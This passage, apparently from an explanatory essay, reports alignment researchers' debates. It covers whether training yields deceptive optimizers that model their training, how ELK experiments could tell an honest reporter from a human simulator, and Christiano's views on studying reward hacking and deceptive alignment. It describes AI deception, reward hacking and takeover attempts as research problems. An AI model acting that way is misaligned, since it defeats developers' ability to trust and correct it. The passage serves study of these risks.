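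Demski and Turner continued to disagree about large networks. Demski thought a big enough network, even before training, already contains small parts that model the training process, alongside parts that represent the intended goal. Training then has to favour one over the other, even though both earn a high reward. Turner replied that the same argument could be used against any loss function, including a perfect one, so it would prove that no loss function is safe. He also thought the argument singled out one hypothesis from an enormous range of motives that early training might strengthen. He said an AI might eventually model its training and deceive its developers, but "not right away"; he expected simple features to form first and to steer what the network learns later.

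Demski suspected that any solution would require training that looks inside the network as well as at its outputs. He called simplicity the crux. If somebody had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process, he would regard the problem of hidden, deceptive optimizers as basically solved. As far as he knew, people had tried to argue that some measure does this, but nobody had succeeded. ARC's builder had run into the same difficulty with penalties on complexity.

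### What experiments on latent knowledge can settle

Turner's proposal raises the question of how much an experiment could show about ELK. EleutherAI, a research group with its own ELK project, notes that the most common way to investigate what a model knows is to ask it. A human simulator would do well on many such tests.

Suppose a laboratory checks a reporter's answers on 3,000 randomly chosen clips and finds no errors. It can then be about 95 per cent confident that the reporter would fail this check on fewer than one in 1,000 similar clips. But if the staff judge the answers by watching the footage, a human simulator would pass as easily as a direct translator, however many clips they check.

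The test is more informative if the researchers know something that the people who labelled the training data did not. They could stage 1,000 thefts that the labellers cannot detect and ask the reporter about each one. A reporter that exposed 950 of them would clearly not be simulating the labellers. It might be simulating somebody better informed, such as the researchers, and ARC's breaker had raised this kind of objection to the strategy with the human operator. But the researchers could vary the size of the model, the training method and the difficulty of the thefts, and begin to learn when training usually produces an honest reporter, which is the sort of evidence Turner wanted.

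Such a result would not refute the breaker. The SmartVault counterexamples involve tampering that relies on facts no human knows, so people cannot stage those thefts. An average over thefts that people can stage is evidence about the harder ones only if the reporter behaves the same way on both, and the builder and the breaker disagree about whether it does.

A counterexample also doesn't show how likely a failure is. If developers repeated the training 100 times from different random starting points and got 97 direct translators and 3 human simulators, the breaker would be right that training can produce a simulator, but a developer who trained once would probably get an honest reporter. The possibility is enough for Christiano and colleagues, but someone deciding whether to use the reporter needs to know the chance of getting a simulator, here about 3 per cent, and have an estimate of the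 harm it could do.

Christiano was more hopeful about experiments than his theoretical method might suggest. He told Alfour that researchers could almost certainly do laboratory studies of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, before it became dangerous. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study it in advance too. He recommended methods with no particular reason to fail just when AI becomes capable of catastrophe. For example, developers whose plan depends on understanding a model's internals can check whether they understand the models they already have.

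Alfour did not expect good behaviour in the laboratory to carry over to the real world. Demski was also reluctant to generalize from present systems, and compared doing so to guessing at the landscape beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. Christiano acknowledged a specific way such a generalization could fail. If developers use human raters to train away takeover attempts, the training may work on every model the raters can still judge and fail visibly only after models surpass human ability.
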